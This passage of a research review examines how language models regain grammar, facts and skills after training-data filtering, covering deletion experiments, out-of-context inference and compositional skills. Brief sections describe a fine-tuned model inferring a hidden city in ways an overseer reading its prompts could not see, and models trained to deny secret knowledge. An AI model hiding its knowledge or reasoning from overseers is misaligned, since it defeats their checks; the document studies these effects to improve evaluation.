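
loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The loss is 0.69 when the model is undecided (*m* = 0) and 0.05 when *m* = 3. The gradient shrinks similarly, so the search favours training sentences that support the model's least certain judgments.

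With this loss, they ranked all 2.4 million training sentences by influence. They kept the direct examples, which were the sentences that matched the filter for the phenomenon, and deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained from the same starting weights on the remaining sentences, in the same order, and tested the new model on the held-out pairs. For comparison, they deleted 60,000 matched random sentences and, separately, the 60,000 that shared the most vocabulary with the test.

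Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting the matched random ones in all 75 comparisons (15 phenomena, five models each). The median extra loss was about 12 points, with a range from 3.2 for plural agreement to 44.4 for sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized". Deleting the sentences with similar vocabulary usually changed little. The influential sentences mattered mainly for their own phenomenon. Deleting them lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points but on any other by only 0.3.

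Many of these sentences share part of the target's structure. One test of reflexives uses long subjects such as "a lot of actresses that thought about Alice", and the influential sentences for it include "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". Others count as indirect only because of how the filter defines direct evidence. "It is not positioned to compete with those products" contains the agreement between "those" and a plural noun that another test measures, but the filter did not remove it because "products" isn't on the test's word list. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, so nobody knows how many of the 60,000 a stricter reader would call direct evidence.

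### Why deleting direct examples did less damage

For the five phenomena with at least 60,000 direct examples, Dai and colleagues also deleted a random 60,000 of those examples. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out pairs, and its last column gives the share of direct examples that the random deletion removed.

| Phenomenon | Full corpus | Random deleted | Indirect deleted | Direct deleted | Share of direct deleted |
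|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 69.1 | 87% |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 13% |
| Regular and irregular plurals | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 92.3 | 21% |
| Passives | 86.9 | 86.6 | 80.8 | 84.0 | 57% |
| "At least" and "at most" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 40.1 | 71.3 | 34% |

The indirect sentences were the most influential of more than two million candidates, whereas the direct ones were a random sample, so the comparison doesn't show that indirect evidence is more important than direct evidence. A fairer comparison would use the most influential direct examples.

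Redundancy is another reason, since the deletion in the second row left about 387,000 direct examples in the corpus, more than enough to teach the pattern. The gap between the two deletions is only about five points for relative clauses, where 13% of the direct examples remained.

Direct examples also made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and never more than 34.1%. They were much more common at the very top of the ranking. For example, sentences that combine "there is" or "there are" with a quantifier account for 1.2% of the corpus but 90 of the 100 most influential sentences for that phenomenon. A direct example may therefore teach more than an indirect one, while indirect examples contribute more as a group because there are so many of them.

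Finally, part of the damage may be specific to the test. The search used pairs built from the same templates as the held-out pairs, so it could pick out sentences that favour a particular frame or word. On the "It's herself who" pairs, accuracy fell from 55% to 6%. A model that had only lost the rule should score about 50%, so this one had become strongly biased towards the wrong version. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for patterns the models had barely learned, the deletion may only have shifted such biases. The largest losses mostly came from those patterns, so the median loss is a better guide than the maximum.

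### Invented words

Oba and colleagues found much weaker generalisation. They used invented words to test a small model, trained on 16 million words, on seven grammatical phenomena. The model generally learned from sentences identical to the correct test sentences. It learned from sentences with the same structure but different surrounding words for only about half of the phenomena, and it rarely learned from sentences with a different structure, even after 100 exposures.

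For transitive verbs, extra examples of that last kind made the model worse. It was trained on sentences such as "every lion hunts what no prey can wug", where "what" is the object of the invented verb. It was then tested on whether it preferred a sentence with an object after the verb to one that ended with the verb. It seems to have learned only that "wug" can end a sentence.

Some of the failure comes from the invented words, which were arbitrary symbols without a plural ending. In a follow-up on three kinds of agreement, Oba and colleagues used nonsense nouns that looked like English and took a normal "s". Models scored between 81% and 91% on these without any added examples, compared with 47% to 62% for the symbols, so the ending alone provided most of the information they needed.

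The task also differs from the one in the deletion studies, where the model knows the words and has to extend a rule to a new arrangement of them. In this task, the model has to work out a property of one unfamiliar word, such as whether a wug is male, from a few sentences that mention it. That is closer to learning a fact than a rule, so the weak results don't contradict the stronger ones.

### "Let alone": form without meaning

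"Let alone" is rarer still, with fewer than 300 uses in the BabyLM corpus. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested three restrictions on its form: it can't join two complete clauses, it can't appear in sentences that begin "It is the red box let alone the blue box that…", and it normally needs a negative. They also tested its meaning, for example that if someone couldn't afford the red sunglasses, let alone the black ones, the black ones cost more. The table gives the percentage of items passed. Chance is 25% because a model has to be right with the colours in both orders.

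| Deleted from training | Clauses | "It is…" | Negative | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.1 | 96.5 | 98.6 | 4.9 |
| "Let alone" and similar phrases | 97.6 | 93.7 | 91.9 | 9.3 |
| Those phrases and simple comparatives | 92.1 | 88.9 | 84.9 | 11.2 |
| Every sentence with "let" or "alone" | 0.0 | 7.7 | 62.9 | 6.4 |

The similar phrases were "much less", "never mind" and "not to mention". The models still knew the form after the removal of these phrases and of about 70,000 sentences with "more than" or "less than". They mostly lost it when the form's two words were removed from the corpus, perhaps because they had been using what they knew of each word from elsewhere. That last result is hard to interpret, though, because the models had never seen either word.

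The negative test has a weakness, because models trained without either word still passed it 62.9% of the time. Scivetti and colleagues suspect this is because the comparison sentences, which use "and", are slightly unnatural after a negative. If 62.9% is the real baseline, the retained fraction after the comparatives were deleted is 62%, rather than the 81% calculated from the nominal chance level.

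The meaning scores don't measure the effect of deletion, because even the unfiltered models had not learned the meaning. GPT-4.1, a far larger model, got 94% when asked the same questions in a prompt. The smaller models' scores do show that a model can follow the restrictions on a phrase without understanding it, which a minimal-pair test of form alone would have missed.

### Rules that small models barely learn

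The "poverty of the stimulus" is the argument that children hear too little evidence to work out certain rules of grammar and must therefore be born with some knowledge of them. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* tests such rules using models trained on corpora of 10 to 50 million words, made up largely of transcribed speech. Only 0.22% of sentences gave direct evidence for how to form questions, and 0.067% for reflexives. The researchers deleted this evidence from the training data for one set of models and put it back at its natural rate for another.

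On questions, transformers trained on 50 million words scored 53.8% without the direct evidence in their training data and 54.1% with it. On reflexives, they scored 65.1% without it and 62.1% with it. The direct evidence had no consistent effect across the phenomena.

For questions, the retained fraction of 93% means little, because the models that saw direct examples scored only four points above chance. The test can be passed, since GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of it. The results for questions therefore show how slowly small models learn the rule, and are poor evidence that it survives deletion. Reflexives give somewhat better evidence, because models trained with and without direct examples both scored clearly above chance.

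### How far the grammar results carry over

Most of these models had no more than about 100 million weights and learned from at most 100 million words. The largest grammar deletion that Sindlinger and colleagues know of is their own, at 5.6 billion tokens, which is still tiny by commercial standards. A larger corpus contains more constructions related to the deleted one, which should make rebuilding easier, but it also gives an imperfect filter more chances to miss direct examples. With a large corpus, it would therefore be harder to tell whether a model rebuilt the construction or learned it from examples the filter missed.

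The tests also only require choosing the better of two sentences, which is much easier than using a construction correctly, and far easier than writing a long technical answer in which every step has to be right. A smaller margin between the two sentences could matter a great deal in such an answer even if it doesn't change the minimal-pair score.

The biggest obstacle to applying these results to other kinds of knowledge is that grammatical regularities appear throughout the corpus. The filter for phrases like "a sketch of lights" deleted 18.5% of all sentences, but most of the remaining sentences still showed a verb agreeing with its subject. A laboratory protocol has far fewer related examples. The grammar results make recomposition a serious possibility wherever a filter removes one pattern and leaves many that share its parts. They give much less reason to expect it for knowledge that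 appears in a few specialised documents and has little in common with the rest of the corpus.

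## Facts inferred after the sentences that state them are deleted

Most facts take up far less of a corpus than a grammatical pattern does. Perhaps a dozen sentences connect a minor poet with her birthplace. Yet when Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences supporting particular facts, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. Leakage probably explains some of the surviving facts. In other cases, the model may have guessed correctly or inferred the fact from text that never states it.

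### Deleting the documents that name both entities

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran an early retraining test for facts. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on 305 gigabytes of web text. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They sampled 100 questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document counted for those questions, and trained a second model on the rest.

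Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many matching documents and only slightly on questions that had few. The first model seldom answered the questions with few documents correctly, so accuracy on them could not drop much. The slight drop therefore doesn't show that rare facts are hard to delete.

The sharp drop on common facts required a broad filter. Removing the documents for a few hundred questions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse at everything. The filter also caught a lot of text that didn't state the answers. In a hand-checked sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The deletion removed much of the indirect evidence along with the direct, which may be one reason it worked so well.

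### Removing one name or both

A full retraining run is expensive and doesn't show when the model learned each fact. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reran only a short, early stretch of training. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training). They picked facts that the model first got right at the end of the stretch and still got right later. Then they went back to the checkpoint before the stretch, swapped the relevant documents for unrelated ones and repeated the training. The stretch lasted 500 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

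One version of the experiment replaced every document that mentions both entities in a chosen fact, such as France and Paris, which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above the score for always giving the most common answer. The other version replaced every document that mentions either entity, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents. This stopped the model from learning the chosen facts, while its accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

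The first result doesn't prove that the model inferred anything, because it had already trained on 1,500 to 3,000 steps of unedited text, some of which may have stated the facts outright. But the model in the second version had trained on the same text and still failed, so the documents that mention only one of the two entities must have made a difference. They may contain indirect evidence, or they may just help the model remain able to produce the names.

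Exam questions often don't concern a pair of names, so Nadkarni and colleagues used a keyword search, BM25, to find the documents to replace. For each question the model had just learned, they replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents. The table shows accuracy before and after the edit. For the retained fraction, chance is the highest score possible from giving the same answer to every question, which is between 25% and 28%.

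| Test | 1B model | Retained fraction | 7B model | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 89.8 → 76.0 | 78% | 84.8 → 46.8 | 34% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 88.7 → 70.2 | 70% | 78.0 → 65.3 | 75% |
| SciQ (science) | 89.8 → 48.3 | 36% | 80.6 → 50.6 | 46% |

The retained fractions vary widely and show no consistent effect of model size. Doubling the number of documents per question changed little in exploratory runs. But the search was imprecise. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge samples of the documents matched to the 1B model's facts and exam questions. The share with enough information to answer the question ranged from 9.8% to 61.3%, depending on the test and the search method. Since the search returned so much text that was on topic but didn't contain the answer, it probably also missed some text that did.

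### Replacing every name with a placeholder

Deleting up to 44% of the documents is rarely practical. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) kept the documents but used software to replace the names of people, places and organisations with labels such as PERSON184. Each label stood for the same name throughout a document but could stand for a different name in the next. A model could still learn that poets are born in cities, but could no longer connect what two documents said about Dante.

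They trained pairs of models that differed only in this respect. In their largest run, with 1.7 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, accuracy on LAMA, a test of simple facts, fell from 33.8% to 3.7%. On SQuAD questions asked without the passages that contain the answers, it fell from 27.5% to 1.9%. If chance accuracy is close to zero, the models retained 11% of their accuracy on LAMA and 7% on SQuAD. Most of the factual recall disappeared even though the software missed 10% to 13% of the names.

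These scores exaggerate the effect, however, because Cohen and colleagues normally put placeholders in the test questions as well. A question about Dante's birthplace becomes a question about the birthplace of some numbered person. Even a model that knew the answer couldn't tell who was meant, so the scores would be low whether or not the model had the facts.

Removing the links between named entities evidently doesn't have to damage a model's general knowledge, which may be the more useful finding. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model trained on placeholders scored 48.3% and the ordinary one 43.1%. Cohen and colleagues point out that some clues remain, since a description such as "the 44th President" can identify someone without a name, but they expect such cases to be rare.

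### Good guesses and related facts

Some facts seem to survive without any direct evidence at all. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and tested them on the benchmark of 7,731 facts that Sindlinger and colleagues later used. For each fact they counted the sentences that mention both entities, and fitted a curve to the results:

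probability of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 ÷ (1 + *x*)^α

Here *x* is the number of matching sentences, and α measures how quickly a model learns from them. The best model had an α of 0.12. On this curve, it answers 34% of questions correctly after 10 matching sentences and 49% after 100. With no matching sentences, every model should answer 12% correctly. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time, since a typical question has about 32 possible answers.

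One explanation is leakage, because the count covers single sentences and misses facts spread over two. Another is an answer prior, a tendency to give certain answers regardless of the question. If 30 of the 100 people in a test were born in the United States, a model that always answers "the United States" scores 30% without any information about them, so deleting biographies would not change its score.

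The remaining explanation is that the model infers the answer from related facts. A model that has never read where Anna Kowalska was born may have read that she went to school in Kraków and wrote in Polish. "Poland" is then a sensible answer, though it would be wrong if she was born abroad to Polish emigrants who later moved back. This is a weak form of recomposition, because the model uses evidence about the right person, but that evidence doesn't prove the answer.

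Christoph and colleagues did not measure how much each explanation contributes, but comparing the model's answers for different people can separate answer priors from the other explanations. If the model answers "Poland" far more often for Kowalska than for other people in the test, it must be using something it has read about her or her name. *Connecting the Dots* uses this kind of control in several of its experiments on out-of-context reasoning.

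### How distances can identify a city

In the best-known of those experiments, a model identified Paris from distances in training data that called it City 50337. Three invented records show how distances can identify a city: City 50337 is 5,800 km from New York, 6,500 km from Nairobi and 6,600 km from Delhi. The table compares four candidates, with true distances rounded to the nearest hundred kilometres.

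| Candidate | New York | Nairobi | Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5,800 | 6,500 | 6,600 |
| Brussels | 5,900 | 6,600 | 6,400 |
| London | 5,600 | 6,800 | 6,700 |
| Madrid | 5,800 | 6,200 | 7,300 |

The distance from New York puts the place on a circle that passes close to both Paris and Madrid. The circle around Nairobi crosses the first one at two points, and the distance from Delhi shows which is right. Three records would be enough if the distances were exact.

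The researchers made the task harder by adding a random error of up to 200 km to each distance before rounding it, so a record could be wrong by as much as 250 km. Records this inaccurate still rule out London, which is about 320 km too far from Nairobi, and Madrid, which is nearly 700 km too far from Delhi, but they don't rule out Brussels. However, the training data gave the distance from each hidden place to 500 known cities, and random errors shrink when they are averaged. A single error is typically about 115 km, so the average of 500 is typically off by about 115 ÷ √500, or 5 km. That is small enough to tell Paris from Brussels, which is more than 250 km away.

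A filter that looked for documents naming both City 50337 and Paris would have found nothing to delete. The researchers also left out every known city within 2,000 km of the hidden place, so that no single record would identify it.

They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on these records, with Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos as the hidden places. The models named the correct city 56% of the time on average. They also gave an average probability of 57% to the right local food when it was listed with four foods from nearby countries. GPT-4 did better on these questions, and its error in predicting distances to new cities was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5.

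The inference probably happened during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the records in the prompt and didn't let GPT-3.5 reason in writing, it did no better than the baseline. An overseer who reads a fine-tuned model's prompts and answers would therefore not see how it identified the city.

When the hidden place was Ankara, GPT-3.5 wrongly answered Istanbul, even when the records included distances to other Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French town. The records pointed to the right place, but the model's bias toward famous cities outweighed them. The researchers therefore chose five famous cities, and the 56% would presumably be lower for obscure ones.

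### Coins and functions

The coin experiment tested whether a model can combine evidence when each document contains very little of it. Each document gave the result of one flip. Some models trained on coins that landed on one side 70% of the time, and others on coins that landed on that side 80% of the time. Even a perfect statistician would need at least 122 flips to identify the right coin 90% of the time. In 122 flips, the 70% coin lands on its favoured side about 85 times on average and the 80% coin about 98 times, but either count can easily be off by five.

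The models trained on 1,500 documents per coin. When asked whether a coin's bias was 70% or 80%, all of them leaned towards 80%, but the models trained on 80% coins leaned further. Using only the probabilities the models assigned to the answers, the researchers could tell which coins a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. A test that recorded only the models' chosen answers would not have shown this difference between 70% and 80%. GPT-3.5 could not tell a biased coin from a fair one, whereas GPT-4 did this well.

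In the third experiment, the researchers gave 19 arithmetic functions meaningless names. A typical document showed one input and one output, such as 19 and 6 for a function that divides by three and rounds down. GPT-3.5 could then write a correct definition for most of the simple functions, but it struggled with functions that combine multiplication and addition, such as 3*x* + 2. It defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but *x* + 5 almost never, often answering *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. The researchers don't know why. In a separate run it handled *x* + 883, so it wasn't simply recalling common functions from pretraining.

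All these experiments made inference much easier, because the fine-tuning data contained little except records about the hidden values. In an ordinary corpus, the useful records would be scattered among millions of irrelevant ones. *Connecting the Dots* concludes that the models of its time were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety. But its results are weak evidence about what much stronger models can infer, because they come from models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

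### A secret word

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, on 300 conversations in which an assistant gives hints about a secret word such as "gold". The word itself never appeared in the training data or the prompt. They diluted these conversations with others on unrelated subjects, about ten for each one containing hints.

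When later asked to give hints about any word it liked, the model hinted at the secret word far more consistently than the original model did, and scored about as well as a copy of the original that had the word in its prompt. A second model learned the user's gender from 500 answers that suited that gender but never stated it. It then applied this to new two-choice questions, on which the original model did little better than chance.

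Ten to one is still very mild dilution compared with a pretraining corpus. The hints were also much stronger evidence than a filter would normally leave behind, since the researchers checked that they were enough to identify the word. The result is more useful as a guide to testing. Cywiński and colleagues also trained these models to deny what they knew, so a direct question would have suggested that the knowledge was missing, but a task that required the knowledge revealed it. Developers checking whether a deleted fact is gone should include tasks that require it.

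### Combining two new facts

To name a typical food of City 50337, a model has to connect the number to France and then France to a dish. The models had learned the first connection in fine-tuning and the second in pretraining, and they did fairly well on such questions.

The models did much worse when both parts were new. In the function experiment, GPT-3.5 had to apply one hidden function to the output of another. Its training data included examples of this operation, but only with other functions. It beat the baseline by just 6%. When it had to add or subtract the outputs of two hidden functions, it beat the baseline by 20%. In both cases it had to answer without first writing down any intermediate results.

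One plausible explanation is that the model has to work out the first value internally before using it to find the second, and training on separate records did not reward it for doing so. Knowledge from pretraining may be easier to use as a second step because it appeared in many contexts.

This weakness gives a developer limited protection. If a filter removes a statement that follows from two obscure facts but leaves both facts in the corpus, the model may fail when asked for the statement directly. But a user who suspects the connection can ask for each fact separately and combine them, and a model that reasons in writing may recall and combine them without help.

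### The reversal curse

Models also have trouble using a fact in reverse. *Connecting the Dots* cites earlier research in which models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. For example, a model that has seen a fact only as "Mara Voss wrote *The Salt Road*" may complete that sentence correctly but be unable to answer "Who wrote *The Salt Road*?"

The hidden functions seem to be an exception to the reversal curse. GPT-3.5 was trained only to give the output for an input, but it could often find the input for a given output. The researchers suggest this is because simple functions are less arbitrary than a link between two unfamiliar names, and because the model had already learned to invert them in pretraining. If so, the curse mainly affects arbitrary facts, and a model that has inferred a general rule can use it in both directions.

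The reversal curse matters for deletion mostly because it can make a fact look deleted when the model still has it. A model that can't name the author of *The Salt Road* may still name the book when asked about Mara Voss, so a test that asks only one of the two questions can miss what the model still knows.

### Which other facts have to go

In unlearning research, "deep unlearning" means removing a fact along with enough other facts that nobody can deduce it from the rest. If *K* is the set of facts the model knows and *R* is a set of rules for deriving new ones, the developer wants to remove the smallest subset *D* of *K* such that the target fact no longer follows from the remaining facts under *R*. The same problem arises when a developer filters a corpus, except that *K* is then the set of facts the corpus states.

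A small family shows how quickly this gets complicated. The target is "Ana is Carl's grandmother", and the corpus also contains these five facts:

1. Ana is Ben's mother.
2. Ben is Carl's father.
3. Ben is Dora's father.
4. Carl and Dora have the same parents.
5. Ana is Dora's grandmother.

Deleting only the target fact does not remove it, because it still follows from facts 1 and 2, and also from facts 4 and 5. The developer must also delete one fact from each pair, and the choice matters. If the developer deletes facts 2 and 5, fact 5 can be inferred again from facts 1 and 3, and the target then follows from facts 4 and 5. Deleting facts 2 and 4 works because nothing left in the corpus mentions Carl, but the developer loses two harmless facts to remove one.

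Logical deduction only approximates what a model does. It can overstate the danger, since a model that has to answer immediately may fail to chain two facts or to reverse one. It can also understate the danger. For example, deleting facts 1 and 4 meets the definition, because Carl and Dora might have different mothers and Ana might be the mother of Dora's mother. But the corpus still contains the facts that Ben is the father of both children and that Ana is Dora's grandmother. Most readers would guess the target from those facts, and a model might too.

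No single City 50337 record is enough to identify the place, so there is no particular record to delete. Deleting half of them would leave 250 distances and raise the typical error of the average only from about 5 km to about 7 km. A developer would have to delete nearly all the records, or add much larger errors to them, to make the place hard to identify. Common real-world facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, often have similar support spread across many documents.

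### Arbitrary facts

Other facts have almost no such support. If a corpus states a safe's four-digit combination only once, deleting that sentence leaves 10,000 equally likely possibilities, and reasoning about safes won't narrow them down. Serial numbers and middle names are similar. Once every copy of such a fact is deleted, a model can only guess, although later fine-tuning can still teach it the fact again.

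Many facts fall between these extremes, and deletion may remove only part of them. For example, suppose a developer deletes every document that states an obscure civil servant's date of birth, but the corpus still says that she retired in June 1985 on her 65th birthday. The model can work out that she was born in June 1920, but can only guess which of the 30 days it was. The deletion is successful if the developer wanted to hide her exact birthday, but not if the aim was to hide her age.

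A developer can roughly estimate this before training by asking how well a careful reader could guess the answer from the remaining text. If the reader could do no better than chance, it should be enough to search thoroughly for statements of the fact and delete them. If the reader could narrow the answer to a few candidates, the developer also has to delete related text. In the OLMo 2 experiments, that meant replacing up to 44% of the documents.

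## Skills assembled from other skills after their own examples are deleted

Most skills break down into parts that appear throughout a corpus, whereas a safe's code can't be worked out from general knowledge about safes. A model that has never seen a tax form explained in verse has probably seen plenty of tax advice and verse. Compositional generalisation means doing a task whose parts appeared in training but whose combination did not. A filter that removes every example of the combination usually leaves the parts, because removing them would mean, in this example, deleting tax advice and poetry.

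Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied the effect in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using image generators and artificial pictures of objects that varied in shape, colour and size. They kept some combinations of these properties out of training. The generators learned to draw the missing combinations only after they could handle the separate properties, and the ability then appeared quite suddenly. The researchers' explanation is that success on a combination depends on the product of success on each property.

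Arora and Goyal (2023) argued on theoretical grounds in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that larger models can combine more skills at once, including in combinations that were never in the training data. Many combinations must be missing, because a thousand skills can form about 41 billion different groups of four, far more than any corpus could illustrate properly.

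### Multiplying the parts

Suppose a task has three steps: finding a flaw in a program, working out how to trigger it, and writing code that does so. If success at one step doesn't depend on success at the others, the chance of completing the task is

P(whole) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

| Success at each part | Success on the whole |
|---|---|
| 60% | 22% |
| 70% | 34% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 86% |

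If a task has three independent parts and a model's success rate on each rises from 60% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 22% to 73%, even with no examples of the whole task in training. A filter that removes every such example could therefore hold one model to 22% but leave its successor at 73%.

Better general skills can also make the deleted examples matter less. Take an invented case in which a task has three parts and the model must get all of them right. In a weak model, examples of the whole task might raise the success rate on each part from 60% to 80%. Deleting them would lower the score on the whole task from 51% to 22%, so the model would keep 42% of its score. In a stronger model, the same examples might raise each part only from 90% to 95%. Deleting them would lower the score from 86% to 73%, and the model would keep 85% of it. A deletion experiment on a small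 model can therefore overstate the effect of the same deletion on a large one.

### When the parts aren't independent

Real tasks often violate the independence assumption, since some programs are harder than others at every step. If a model fails all three steps on the same 40% of programs, it completes the task on 60% of them, rather than the 22% that independence would give. If its failures are spread out so that it fails at least one step on every program, it never completes the task. When each step succeeds on 90% of programs, the possible range narrows to between 70% and 90%, so the assumption matters less for strong models.

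If a model can detect that a step failed, it may be able to try again. With two independent attempts, a step that works 60% of the time succeeds 84% of the time, and three such steps in a row all succeed 59% of the time. Retrying helps more in programming, where error messages often show which step went wrong, than in a task like planning a laboratory procedure from memory, where nothing in the conversation reveals the mistake.

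Putting the parts together can be a skill of its own. In *Connecting the Dots*, for example, multiplying GPT-3.5's scores on the separate hidden functions would have greatly overestimated how well it could chain two of them. The formula can account for this with another factor, the chance of combining the parts correctly when each part is available. If that factor is close to zero, improving the parts won't help much, and deleting examples of the whole task may keep it there.

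The chance of success also depends on the number of steps. A task with ten independent steps succeeds about 35% of the time when each step works 90% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A long procedure can therefore seem safely beyond a model's ability until the general skills behind it become very reliable.

### Translation without translated pages

A model can learn to read French and write English without seeing a translation. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether those two skills are enough for it to translate. They built three corpora of 120 billion tokens, each half English and half French, German or Spanish. They then made a reduced version of each by removing the documents that contained both languages, about 2% of the total. They trained models with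 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on the full and reduced corpora for the same number of steps.

To find these documents, they used software that identifies each sentence's language, then had a large language model check and sort the candidates. About 14% were parallel documents, which give the same content in both languages, such as French theses with abstracts in both French and English. Another 72% mixed the languages without translating, as people do on forums. In the remaining 14%, the passages in the two languages were unrelated, as in an English text about forest fires that ended with a French notice about Flash Player.

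The researchers then put back either the parallel documents or the mixed ones and trained again. They scored translation with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. They also used two tests made up of questions about a passage. In MLQA, only the question was in a different language from the passage, while in XQuAD the answer had to be in the other language too. The table gives average scores.

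| Test | Full corpus | Bilingual documents removed | Parallel put back | Mixed put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| XQuAD (% exact answers) | 30.4 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 29.5 |
| MLQA (% exact answers) | 21.7 | 23.2 | 22.1 | 19.7 |

Translation kept 44% of its score, assuming a chance score of zero. Putting back the parallel documents, about 0.3% of the corpus, restored most of the loss. Putting back the mixed documents, which were about five times as numerous, restored far less. The translation averages used here are the published ones. Averaging the published scores for the six separate directions gives slightly higher figures for the three reduced corpora (10.3, 21.2 and 13.8), but the pattern is the same.

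The effect of the mixed documents varied by language pair. They did not help with English into German, where the score was 5.0 without any bilingual documents, 4.6 with the mixed ones, and 16.2 on the full corpus. For Spanish into English, they raised the score from 8.3 to 16.0, more than half of the way to the full-corpus score of 21.4. A model can evidently learn some translation from text that mixes languages without translating, at least for some language pairs.

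### Why translation suffered

Shao and colleagues examined 1,000 attempts to translate English into German. The model trained on the full corpus answered in German 87% of the time, while the one trained without bilingual documents did so only 44% of the time. Most of the second model's other answers repeated the English. Its German answers were also worse, scoring 7.7 compared with 17.4 for the full-corpus model's German answers.

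The deletion therefore roughly halved both the chance of writing in the right language and the quality of the result. Multiplying the two remaining fractions predicts a score 22% of the full model's, and the actual score was 31%. BLEU isn't a simple average over sentences, so an exact match was unlikely, but the example shows how two moderate losses can combine into a large one.

The German answers usually kept the main idea but lost the details. The model turned "kids" into "family" in "He's a hero to his kids and his wife", and it dropped "immediately" from "The students should receive a grant immediately".

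The models' internal representations show the same weakness. The researchers took a sentence in one language and checked whether the most similar representation in the other language belonged to its translation. In a middle layer, it did 93.7% of the time for the full model and 92.5% for the model without bilingual documents. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7% to 55.1%, and in an earlier layer from 40.7% to 19.7%. So the model without bilingual documents still represented whole sentences similarly in both languages, but it matched individual words to their translations less reliably.

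This makes sense if the link between "kids" and "Kinder" is close to an arbitrary fact. A model can partly infer the link from context, because both words occur near words for schools and parents, but so do "family" and "Familie". A translated page shows which words correspond. Translation needs thousands of these links, and a general ability to read and write both languages can't supply them all.

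Some of the 44% that survived may come from translations the search missed. The search only caught documents in which at least roughly one or two per cent of the text appeared to be in the second language, so a long English article with one translated French phrase would have stayed in the training data. The rest may come from names, shared words and the similar contexts in which matching words appear. All four languages use the Latin alphabet and share many words, which probably made translation between them easier to rebuild than translation between, say, English and Korean.

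### The effect of model size on translation

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) ran an earlier deletion experiment in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. To study PaLM, a large language model from Google, they trained smaller models on a similar mixture of data. Translation pairs made up only 0.5% of that data. Removing them hurt translation significantly in a model with 1 billion parameters, but less in one with 8 billion.

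The multiplicative model predicts this, because the larger model should be better at the parts. But the researchers aimed to remove only most of the translation pairs, and a larger model may also learn more from the few that remain, so the experiment doesn't separate assembly from leakage. It does suggest that a 1.35-billion-parameter model's loss of more than half its BLEU score doesn't reliably predict what would happen in a commercial model.

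### The cross-language skills that held

The question-answering scores in the table are better evidence that a model can combine skills. The model trained without bilingual documents had seen hardly any text that paired a question in one language with a passage in another, yet it kept about 90% of its XQuAD score and all of its MLQA score. The XQuAD drop of 2.9 points isn't much larger than the changes in MLQA, where deletion raised the score by 1.5 points and the mixed documents lowered it again by 3.5. With only one training run per corpus, the XQuAD drop and the MLQA changes could both be noise. If the XQuAD drop is real, the most likely reason is that XQuAD requires an answer in the other language, which takes a little translation.

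Shao and colleagues also report that scores on tests of understanding and reasoning hardly changed, but those results are weaker evidence about assembly. The German version of such a test is entirely in German, and the model had read 60 billion tokens of German, so bilingual documents were never the direct evidence for it. Some scores were also at chance with or without the deletion. The models scored 51.9% and 52.0% on a test of whether two German sentences mean the same thing, where guessing earns 50%. They scored 22.9% and 24.1% on the German version of a science exam with mostly four-option questions.

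### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. Given "cold → hot, tall → short, wet →", a model should answer "dry". Hardly any documents are written to teach this, so it seems a good candidate for a skill that no deletion could remove.

*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) found that removing parallel structures from the training data cut in-context learning accuracy by 51%, compared with 2% for a random deletion. These structures are pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. The researchers identified them by checking whether training on one phrase made the other easier to predict. The drop persisted when they excluded simple repetition of the same words.

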